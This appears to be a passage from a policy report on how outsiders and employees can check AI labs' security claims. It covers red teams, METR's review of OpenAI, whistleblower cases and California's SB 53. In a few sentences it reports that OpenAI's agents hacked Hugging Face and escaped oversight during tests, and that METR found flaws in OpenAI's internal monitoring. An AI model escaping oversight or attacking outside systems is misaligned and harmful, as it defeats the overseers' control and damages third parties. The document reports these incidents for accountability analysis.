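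They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and METR published an account in October. A penetration tester would seldom get so much information or be able to tell the public so much. But there were only two of them, working for three weeks, and they presumably spent some of that time learning what an OpenAI engineer already knew. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July and did not assess changes that OpenAI was already making.

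Three other outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states at the start that, except where the text indicates otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Readers of a lab's own redacted report have no such assurance from an outsider.

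Neither project tested whether someone could steal OpenAI's model weights. The same arrangement could probably work for weight security, although a lab would have more reason to worry about what the visitors learned. Anthropic, which now has its own embedded evaluators, plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this kind of access. Anthropic says the proposal will cover who pays the evaluators, what they need to see and how to protect their independence.

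### Objections to internal teams

An internal red team's pay and promotions may depend on the managers whose work it tests, which would give its members a reason to soften their findings. Baig made a similar objection in December 2023, when Central Security wanted six more months of exercises to improve its detection of abuse by employees. He said the team couldn't evaluate its own solutions without "auditing itself", and that internal audit or the compliance team should evaluate them.

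A company can answer this objection by sending the results to its board or internal auditors as well as to the managers concerned. The 2022 audit at WhatsApp suggests that this can work, but auditors can meet resistance too. Baig says that when he asked in January 2024 for an audit of access to WhatsApp's data, an audit director told him that the security chief's team would block it and say they already knew about the problems. Hiring a penetration testing firm may not help much, because the same managers often choose the firm and receive its report. The firm's staff can be blunter than employees, but they usually can't publish what they find.

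Employees may also overlook the same things as the people who designed the defences. Baig complained that Meta's security staff concentrated on employees who spied on users and neglected outsiders who might steal data in bulk. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does almost the opposite, covering criminal groups but leaving out privileged insiders. A red team that adopted its employer's priorities would miss outsiders at Meta and privileged insiders at Anthropic. Recruiting testers from elsewhere helps, and Baig had been at WhatsApp for only about seven months when he ran his exercise.

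A company can estimate how much its own team misses by having outsiders search the same systems separately. Suppose employees find 20 flaws and outsiders find 12, with 8 flaws on both lists. The employees found two-thirds of the flaws the outsiders found, so they may have found about two-thirds of all flaws, which would make the total 30. Together the groups found 24, so about 6 would remain undiscovered. If only 3 flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 80, with 51 still to find.

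Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the second group is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first group found it. In practice some flaws are obvious to everyone, so the true number of flaws is probably higher than the estimate. Anthropic could make this kind of estimate for jailbreaks, but in October it reported only which side had the better results, not how much their findings overlapped.

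The objection about scope is harder to answer, because managers normally decide what a red team may attack. If Anthropic asked a team to test only its ASL-3 claim, nobody would simulate an attack by a privileged engineer. The company's 2024 plans for simulated insider attacks show that an exercise can test more than the public claim covers, but only if management wants it to. Outsiders face the same limit, since a penetration tester's contract lists the permitted targets and OpenAI's visitors examined one system.

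Managers sometimes have good reasons to refuse a target, such as when an attack could interrupt a service customers rely on. The testers might then use a copy of the system or work through the attack on paper. They could also send the board or an outside auditor a list of the targets management refused and the reasons it gave. The list would stop readers from mistaking an untested system for a safe one, though it would not reveal what was wrong with that system.

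### Access and independence

Employees with inside access can find out whether a defence has a gap, how many people could use it, what the logs recorded and how quickly anyone responded. Outsiders can learn these things too, if the company gives them enough access and time. Their independence mainly gives the public a reason to believe the findings and a better chance of hearing about them when they embarrass the company, though a fresh view can also help outsiders find gaps.

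The WhatsApp testers had access but weren't independent, and five years later the public can't tell whether their main finding was correct. METR's visitors to OpenAI were independent and had access, but only for three weeks. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. METR has not evaluated that statement. An OpenAI engineer who works on the monitoring system could probably check the fixes, but the public would need someone independent to confirm them.

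## When employees disputed a security claim, who was right?

Nobody has publicly settled whether Attaullah Baig was right about WhatsApp's security, or whether Peiter Zatko was right about Twitter's. Employees have also criticised security at OpenAI, the software company SolarWinds, the Georgia Institute of Technology and the defence contractor MORSECORP. Of these four, only MORSECORP admitted facts that contradicted its earlier statements.

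An employer can punish someone unfairly for a mistaken warning, so how a company treated an employee is weak evidence of how well it protected its systems.

### A memo at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling future AI systems that might be much smarter than people. He wrote an internal memo about the company's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important research secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and he gave his account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June.

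Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises his account. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident at the company, he sent it to a couple of board members. He says the board then "hassled leadership about security", and human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo.

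OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking internal information. He says the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, which he called normal practice at the time. According to him, the company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, by 2027 or 2028. He says that timeline was already public.

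By his own account, the memo wasn't the only ground for his dismissal. He says the company told him that the document alone would have led to a warning, and that the memo was why he was fired instead. He had also declined to sign the staff letter calling for Sam Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023, and he says a company lawyer later asked him about his team's loyalty. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some colleagues said they had found him abrasive. Even if the leak was a pretext, managers could have had motives unrelated to the memo.

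OpenAI denies that the memo played any part in his departure. Blaze Media's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023, raising questions about foreign actors* quotes a spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, who said that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also said the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. The denial came some weeks after the interview. In June, thezvi's *OpenAI #8* noted that more than a week had passed without a response and warned readers that they had heard only one side.

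The dispute is hard to resolve partly because OpenAI had said little in public that the memo could contradict. In July 2023, it and six other companies promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats to protect unreleased model weights, but a company can keep that promise and still have very poor security.

Aschenbrenner was probably right in the sense that OpenAI could not have withstood the most capable state attackers in 2023. Even in 2026, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could. But "egregiously insufficient" also implies that OpenAI was doing much less than it should have. To judge that, someone would need to know what defences OpenAI had and what was reasonable for an AI company at the time.

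### The breach that only staff knew about

At an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, OpenAI executives told employees about a serious breach. They also informed the board. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems early that year and stolen details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

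The public learned of the breach only when the Times reported it in July 2024. Executives had decided not to announce it because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

For about 15 months, anyone who had attended the meeting knew more than the public about how well OpenAI protected its research. Aschenbrenner's memo had warned that both the company's secrets and its model weights could be stolen. The breach was direct evidence that an outsider could obtain some of the secrets, but not that one could obtain the weights, which the hacker hadn't reached. It also didn't show that a foreign government could get in, though if one person working alone could, a government probably could too.

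This may not have been the incident that led Aschenbrenner to approach the board. Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (2024) quotes the Times report that he had "alluded to the breach" on the podcast. Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board before Aschenbrenner joined the company. But he says his incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo as an employee. If both are right about the timing, there were two incidents, and the public has heard almost nothing about the second.

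It remains unverified whether the memo was accurate, whether it caused his dismissal, and what incident he was responding to. The memo, the HR warning, the dismissal letter and the board's records would probably settle most of this, but none of them is public. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly compared the memo with the company's defences at the time.

### SolarWinds and its Security Statement

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers working for a state had inserted malicious code into Orion, one of its main products. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The SEC alleged, among other things, that a "Security Statement" on the company's website was false.

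The statement was fairly specific. SolarWinds said it followed a cybersecurity framework from the US standards agency NIST, monitored its networks, used a secure process to develop software, required strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed for their jobs.

The SEC compared these assurances with what staff had written to one another. In a 2018 presentation, an engineer called the company's remote access arrangements "not very secure" and warned that an attacker could use them without anyone noticing until it was too late. Brown wrote in one presentation that the company's critical assets were in a very vulnerable state, and in another that access to critical systems was "inappropriate". Investors alleged in a separate suit that SolarWinds' global cybersecurity strategist had resigned in protest after the company refused to reform, and that the password to an internal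 update server had been publicly available online for years. SolarWinds settled that suit for $26 million in 2022.

Most of these employees were describing problems to colleagues, often to get them fixed, and had not accused the company of deceiving anyone. The SEC compared their warnings with the public statement years later. The warnings could be accurate without contradicting the statement, because the company could restrict access in most places and still have one dangerous route into its network.

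### What the court decided

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case on 18 July 2024. He rejected the claims about the company's securities filings, its disclosures about the hack and its internal accounting controls (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). Only the claims about the Security Statement survived. He closely examined two parts of the statement, on access and passwords, and allowed the SEC to challenge all of it.

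He also rejected claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which SolarWinds had praised its own security in general terms, because he considered such language too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The ruling suggests that companies have an incentive to be vague, at least under US securities law, because specific descriptions of security can expose them to a fraud claim that general boasts do not. A lab that publishes a list of its controls may therefore take a larger legal risk than one that promises only "appropriate" security.

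At that stage of a case, a US court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so the judge did not find that the Security Statement was false. The two sides then had to exchange documents and question witnesses, which gave them much better evidence than the public had.

SolarWinds said this evidence cleared it. In April 2025 the company asked for a ruling without a trial. MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025) quotes the company's argument that the SEC now admitted SolarWinds had "routinely implemented each of the challenged policies". If SolarWinds described the SEC's concession fairly, the concession seriously weakened the agency's case, because the SEC had originally alleged widespread failures. The SEC opposed the request.

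By then, the SEC and SolarWinds were arguing about how often a control must fail before a description of it is false. One weak password contradicts a promise that every password is strong, but not a statement that the company has a password policy and usually enforces it. The two sides had also disagreed about which standard to use. The SEC cited internal assessments that found many controls missing, and SolarWinds objected that some of those assessments used a longer NIST list intended for federal systems, not the framework named in the Security Statement.

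Judge Engelmayer never ruled on the company's request. He had scheduled a hearing for 22 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Reaches Settlement With SolarWinds Over Sunburst Breach* (2025), but on 2 July the parties told him they had agreed on a settlement in principle. They never completed it, and on 20 November the SEC dropped the case permanently without a payment or an admission. The agency's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) says only that it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

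American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that SolarWinds' chief executive said afterwards that his team had acted with integrity throughout. The dismissal is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that the Security Statement was true. The SEC could have lost at trial even if the statement was false, because it also had to prove that the company and Brown had knowingly, recklessly or negligently deceived investors. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that this would have been hard, because SolarWinds wrote the statement for customers and published it nearly a year before it sold shares to the public, and Brown hadn't drafted it.

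The hack does not settle the question either, because a capable state can break into a company that enforces every policy on its website. The employees' warnings are still good evidence that SolarWinds had weaknesses at the time, but nobody has established that the weaknesses were bad enough to make the public statement false.

American Banker also reports industry fears that the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal assessments. Security officers who expect a regulator to quote their reports in court may put less in writing. Managers would then have more trouble seeing their own company's weaknesses, and anyone who later wanted to check a public claim would have less evidence.

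### How a defence contractor's score works

The US Department of Defense has a more exact way of describing its contractors' security. Companies and universities that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 requirements in a NIST document called SP 800-171. For most contracts, they must also give the department a score showing how many they have met. In the cases below, the contractors submitted the scores themselves.

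A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each unmet requirement. The size of the deduction depends on how much damage that gap could cause.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Possible effect of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of defence information |
| 3 | 14 | A specific, confined effect on security |
| 1 | 51 | A limited or indirect effect |

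These deductions add up to 313 points, so the lowest possible score is −203 (110 − 313). The one remaining requirement, a written plan describing the system and its security, has no point value because without the plan there is nothing to score. Two of the five-point requirements allow partial credit.

The scale is easy to misread because zero is far above the bottom. A contractor with a score of zero has lost 110 of the 313 points, or about a third. A contractor has to miss most of the important requirements to get a large negative score.

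### MORSECORP's 104 and -142

In January 2021, MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a security score of 104 out of 110 to the Department of Defense. It was therefore claiming that it had failed to meet at most six requirements. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its score was -142.

The consultant's score means the company lost 252 points, about 80% of those available. The Record reports that the company was failing to meet 78% of the requirements, or about 86 of them, so it was meeting roughly 24 after claiming to meet at least 104. The average unmet requirement was worth about 2.9 points, close to the average for the whole list, so the gaps were not mainly in the minor requirements.

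MORSECORP's head of security, Kevin Berich, sued the company in January 2023, according to the law firm Foley (2025). He used the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep part of any money recovered. The government subpoenaed the company that March, and it corrected its score in June, 11 months after hearing from the consultant.

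In 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company admitted the two scores and the delay. It also admitted that it had not fully implemented the required controls between January 2018 and February 2023, and that the absence of some of them could have led to significant exploitation of its network or the theft of defence information. For nearly five years it had used an outside email provider without ensuring that the provider met the required security standards.

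MORSECORP's original score was almost certainly far too high. The company did not admit that its score had already been -142 in January 2021, and the consultant's finding came 18 months later, so its security could in theory have deteriorated in between. But the company would have had to stop meeting about 80 requirements in that time, and it admitted that its controls were incomplete throughout.

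### Georgia Tech's score of 98

The dispute at Georgia Tech was largely about what a security score described. In December 2020 the university gave the Department of Defense a score of 98 for its whole campus. Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, senior members of its cybersecurity compliance team, sued the university under the False Claims Act in 2022. The government took over part of their case in 2024.

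The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology* alleges that Georgia Tech had no campus-wide IT system and had scored a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment. By this account, the score of 98 did not describe any of the university's real systems for defence information. A correctly calculated score can still mislead if it describes the wrong system. For example, an accurate audit of an AI lab's public service could mislead readers about how securely the lab stores its model weights.

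The government also alleged that Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab, which did sensitive cyber-defence research, had no security plan until February 2020, and that the plan it then adopted left out some of the computers it should have covered. The government said the lab ran no antivirus software until December 2021, and that the university had approved this, against its own policy, to satisfy the professor in charge. According to the complaint, the university often gave way to "star researchers" who brought in large contracts and found the security rules troublesome.

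Georgia Tech denied the allegations and generally argued that its contracts were for basic research, which was exempt from some of the rules. Craig and Koza could therefore have been right that the lab lacked antivirus software but wrong that it had broken a contract. They knew the university's systems well, but whether the exemption applied was a legal question that they could not settle with technical knowledge.

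In September 2025 the university's contracting affiliate agreed to pay $875,000, of which Craig and Koza received $201,250. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* states that the claims were only allegations and that liability had not been determined.

The payment was less than 3% of the more than $30 million that the two contracts at issue brought in, according to the Health Care Compliance Association's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025). The payment may have been small because the government doubted its case, or because both sides wanted to avoid a trial. The association notes that defending such a suit often costs more than settling it, so an organisation may reasonably pay even if it believes it did nothing wrong.

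Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025) explains that Craig and Koza also alleged that Georgia Tech had hundreds of defence contracts and had failed to implement the required controls properly, but the government concentrated on one lab. The settlement provides little evidence about whether Craig and Koza were right about the rest of the university.

### Why MORSECORP's case was easier to settle

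MORSECORP had made a specific claim, there was an agreed standard for testing it, and the government could demand the company's records. The disputes at the other organisations lacked at least one of these or went less smoothly.

| Organisation | How specific was the claim? | Was there an agreed standard? | Who could demand records? | What did the dispute establish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It had made only general promises | No | No court or agency is known to have tried | Staff learned of a breach in 2023; the rest is disputed |
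| SolarWinds | It described particular policies | Only in part, and the parties argued over which list to use | The SEC, through the court | Employees had warned of weaknesses, but no court decided whether the public statement was false |
| Georgia Tech | It gave a score of 98 | Yes, but it disputed how far the rules applied | The Department of Justice, through the court | It paid to end the case, without a finding of liability |
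| MORSECORP | It gave a score of 104 | Yes | The Department of Justice, by subpoena | It admitted that a consultant had scored it at -142 and that required controls were missing |

The Georgia Tech case shows that these three conditions don't guarantee an answer. Berich also had an outside consultant's score that contradicted his employer's on the same scale, which Craig and Koza apparently lacked. MORSECORP could hardly argue that its head of security had misunderstood the system when its own consultant had reached the same conclusion. The company had known about the low score for six months when Berich sued, which made it harder to describe the uncorrected figure as an honest mistake.

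Four organisations are too few to prove a general rule, and they differ in other ways. OpenAI's dispute was partly about why it had dismissed an employee. SolarWinds faced a fraud charge that depended on what investors would have thought. The defence cases involved government money, which gave the Department of Justice a reason to investigate and the employees a chance of a large payment.

Still, the comparison gives some idea of what an engineer at an AI lab could prove. "Highly protected" is more like the assurances in SolarWinds' statement than a numerical score. Google DeepMind's use of RAND's levels is closer to a score, but RAND has no equivalent of the 110-point calculation, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a lab had reached SL2. A lab with defence contracts might also have to submit a score under SP 800-171, but it would cover systems that handle the government's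 information, and these may not include the ones that store model weights.

### The disputes nobody hears about

Employees look fairly credible in these cases, but the cases are not a random sample. If an engineer reports a gap, learns that it is a documented exception and drops the matter, nobody outside the company hears about it. The same is true if the engineer is right and the security team quickly fixes the problem.

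Disputes that become public can make employees seem right more often, and companies less responsive, than they are. In an example with invented numbers, there are 100 internal disputes, and the employee is right in 50. The company quietly fixes 40 of the 50 real problems, and five of the other ten become public. Of the 50 mistaken employees, 49 accept an explanation or give up, and one goes to the press. The public hears about six disputes, and the company resisted in all of them. Because the employee was right in five of the six, a reader might conclude that employees are right 83% of the time and that companies ignore them. In this example, employees were right half the time, and the company fixed 80% of the real problems.

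The known cases could also make staff look less reliable than they are, if employees who were right were more likely to keep quiet than those who were mistaken. Employees with accurate information may stay silent because they have signed confidentiality agreements or have a lot to lose. According to thezvi, Aschenbrenner was close to receiving nearly a million dollars in OpenAI shares when he lost his job, and he refused to sign the exit documents that would have let him keep them. Someone who signed similar terms might have had stronger evidence that never became public.

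Lawyers also select the cases that reach court, since those who work for a share of the recovery have good reason to turn away employees with weak evidence. Many of the cases they accept remain secret for years because courts keep False Claims Act suits under seal while the government investigates. Julie Bracker, the lawyer for the Georgia Tech whistleblowers, told the Health Care Compliance Association that her firm had more than a dozen cybersecurity cases under seal and was investigating another dozen. She benefits from more such cases, but if her figures are accurate, the published settlements may be only a small part of the total.

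SolarWinds, by contrast, came to attention because of a hack. Investigators then searched years of internal messages for warnings, and they would probably have found some at almost any large company, because engineers often complain about security, even at companies that haven't been hacked. Finding out how much such complaints reveal would require comparing them with complaints from similar companies whose security turned out to be sound, and those companies have little reason to publish theirs.

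## Where can an employee report that a security claim is false?

An employee who believes a lab's security claim is false can tell the company, a government authority or the public. The company is best placed to check the report and fix the fault, but it may not want to admit that it misled people. A government can demand records and punish retaliation, though in many places only when somebody has broken a law. Employees who go to the press or resign publicly usually have the least protection.

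Suppose an engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco, whose work includes reading access logs, sees that an automated program has been reading model weights for months without a second person's approval. The company's August Risk Report, which describes the situation on 15 July 2026, lists two-party approval among the company's controls, and the program was still reading weights without that approval on that date. The engineer found no exception for such programs in the fuller version of the report, and the team that runs the control doesn't know of one.

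### Reporting inside Anthropic

In July 2026 Anthropic listed three ways for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The engineer might get the program's access removed just by telling the security team. But that would not settle whether the company had told the public something false, and the company might repeat the claim in its next Risk Report.

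The engineer would raise that question through Anthropic's policy on reporting RSP noncompliance. Anthropic first published the policy in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. AIWI called it the first such publication by a leading AI company that was not a response to regulators or a scandal.

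Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, an engineer can ask informally whether something looks like a breach, but this does not trigger an investigation. To get one, the engineer has to make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. The difference is easy to miss, and someone who has only raised a problem informally might wait months for a result without realizing that no investigation was opened.

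AIWI reported that an outside company, NAVEX, runs Anthropic's hotline and that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time. Reports about that officer's own conduct go to Anthropic's president. The board receives an update every quarter, so the officer cannot easily keep a serious report from it for long.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is a sensible person to report to but may have a conflict of interest. In the dispute about cloud providers' staff, Anthropic's policy left judgment calls about its meaning to the same officer. The officer could agree that the program had no approver and still decide that this did not breach the policy. The engineer would probably do best to rely on the company's promise to keep its practice in line with the Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes. That promise is easier to apply to one missing approval than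 the company's promise to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic advises staff to leave protected technical detail out of their reports. This is reasonable, because a description of an unprotected way to reach the model weights would help a thief, and the hotline belongs to another company. The engineer can name the published control, give the dates and say which internal team holds the records. But a report without this detail is easier to misunderstand or dismiss, especially if it is anonymous and the investigator cannot question the engineer in person.

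Reporting anonymously may not hide the engineer's identity well either. If 15 people can read the log and only three have recently asked about approvals, one of those three probably wrote a report about those approvals. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, warns that AI companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters, and that California law does not explicitly forbid them to try.

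Anthropic prohibits retaliation against people who report RSP noncompliance and describes such reports as legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic had in mind. AIWI also noted that the policy does not cover other misconduct or breaches of law, and that Anthropic had not published its separate policies for those. Anthropic did commit to checking how well the policy works through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI said no other leading AI company had publicly done this.

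### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after a year of disputes with staff that included its dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner. The policy is broader than Anthropic's. OpenAI employees can use it to report suspected breaches of the law or company rules to a manager, the legal or human resources team, or an anonymous hotline. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also invites employees to use these channels to raise concerns about how it carries out the framework, and promises to track and investigate possible noncompliance.

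If the engineer in the example worked at OpenAI, sending the report would therefore be straightforward. Proving a breach would be harder, because the framework requires only "appropriate" security. An investigator could accept every fact in the report and still conclude that the remaining controls were good enough.

xAI claimed it could stop "a motivated non-state actor", which is specific enough for an engineer to challenge, but it has said little about who would receive the challenge. In December 2025, AIWI listed xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral as companies that had published no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. xAI's staff may have a good unpublished policy, but former employees who are worried about something they saw, and job candidates, cannot easily find out what it promises.

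### Do internal channels work?

A company's reporting hotline may not work. Eugene Soltes, an accounting researcher at Harvard Business School, contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with inquiries about four kinds of alleged misconduct. He reported in *Paper Versus Practice* (2020) that about a fifth of the companies had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced messages or a wrong web link.

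Soltes's method is convincing because he used the hotlines himself instead of asking companies about them. It tests whether a message gets through and how the company first responds, but not whether the company corrects a real fault or whether the employee's career suffers afterwards. No AI lab is known to have published a similar test, although sending a trial report each quarter would be an easy way for a lab to find problems in its reporting channel.

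In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch compared how many internal reports companies received with their later lawsuits and government fines, allowing for differences such as size. NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's hotline, gave them records of more than a million reports at publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. In a 2018 summary of the research, Stubben and Welch wrote that a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years.

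So a company that would otherwise face 100 lawsuits might face 93, a modest difference. The hotline may not be the cause, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment or expense fraud, which a human resources department knows how to investigate. But the study is evidence against the common assumption that many reports mean a badly behaved company. A lab that received no reports about its security in a year might have excellent security, or its employees might not trust the hotline.

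Reporting internally also carries a risk of retaliation. AIWI cites SEC figures that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside the company, as had 95% of those in its documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same 1,000 whistleblowers and 20 of them suffered retaliation, those 20 would include 19 of the 750 who reported internally first and one of the other 250, making the risk about six times as high for internal reporters. The figures describe different groups, so this is only a rough indication, but a higher risk makes sense because a manager cannot punish a report without knowing about it.

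### California's Senate Bill 53

An internal channel can't protect the engineer against a company that ignores its own policy, so the law matters too. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied to "frontier developers", AI companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the relevant duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI thought in January 2026 that OpenAI was the only publicly known large developer, but Anthropic also treats SB 53 as binding on itself.

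The framework that SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish and follow is its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which is separate from the RSP. Both documents cover security, so the engineer needs to find out which of them, if either, promises the missing control.

If the developer promises two-party approval for access to weights in its Frontier Compliance Framework, not having that control may itself violate SB 53, which penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If the control is mentioned only in the Risk Report, the engineer can cite SB 53's ban on false statements. The ban prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer from making one about its compliance with its framework. The Risk Report probably falls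 under the first part of the ban because it is a statement about managing catastrophic risk.

The ban on false statements exempts those that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the people who wrote the August report had asked the security team, and the team honestly believed that every request for weights needed an approver, the statement would be wrong but probably not illegal. The exception does not apply to the duty to comply with the framework.

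This gives an internal report some legal weight even if the company does nothing. Once the engineer has told the Responsible Scaling Officer about the missing approvals, Anthropic would find it harder to call it an honest mistake if it repeated the claim in its next Risk Report. MORSECORP was in a similar position after its consultant told it that its security score was −142. The engineer should therefore keep a note of when they made the report, without copying confidential records to a personal account.

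A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of these rules, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI, the publicity would probably matter more than the money.

#### Whom the law protects

California law gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that results in death, injury or loss of property. The state's older whistleblower law covers every industry and gives other employees some protection, but only when they report suspected violations of law.

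| Who reports | A violation of SB 53, such as a false statement | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | An anonymous internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected | Large developers must provide one |
| Other employee | Protected under the older law | Not protected by SB 53 | Unclear |
| Contractor | Generally not protected | Generally not protected | Not required |

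Nobody knows exactly how many engineers are "covered". LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone responsible for information security, because their work addresses the risk of unauthorised access to weights. It also thinks a court might limit the definition to a lab's safety team, or even part of that team. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill made fewer people eligible.

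The engineer who reads access logs has a fairly good argument for being covered, and a better one than a researcher who noticed the same program while debugging an experiment. But the difference matters less than some of the criticism suggests when the complaint is about a false claim. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that all employees now have protection when they report violations, and a materially false statement about security can be a violation. LawAI adds that this protection is new for employees who correct a company's statements about its safety framework, although it covers only reports to a government authority or inside the company.

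Both groups need "reasonable cause to believe" that they are reporting a violation. They don't have to be right, so an engineer who misread an honest exception could still be protected. The anonymous channel requires only good faith. LawAI found that an employee with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies them and retaliates.

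If Anthropic punished a covered engineer, the engineer would have to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the engineer even without the report. This helps the employee, because employers often say they dismissed someone for poor performance, as Meta and Twitter did. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can award the engineer's legal fees if the engineer wins. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would not deter a large AI company.

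#### What happens to the report

A large developer must give a covered employee who uses its anonymous channel monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but it can't send a report to an officer or director accused in it. Anthropic's quarterly board updates fit this requirement, but Anthropic publicly describes its anonymous channel as covering only breaches of the RSP, which is separate from its SB 53 document.

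Outside the company, the engineer could report to the Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority. The Attorney General's office must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority, but it has no duty to investigate every report or tell the engineer what it found. From 2027, it must also publish an anonymized annual summary of covered employees' reports. LawAI objects that these channels do not guarantee confidentiality, and that the Attorney General has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law.

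In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so laws other than SB 53 can apply to a misleading assurance.

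According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI answered subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, an employee could help by telling investigators which records exist, without having to hand them over. An investigator who knows that a particular log exists can demand it by name rather than ask for "all relevant records" and possibly spend months arguing with the company's lawyers.

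Outside watchdogs can enforce some of SB 53 without help from staff, because anyone can notice that a public document is missing. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised. But only someone with inside access can notice if a control on Anthropic's published list doesn't work.

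### A weak defence that breaks no rule

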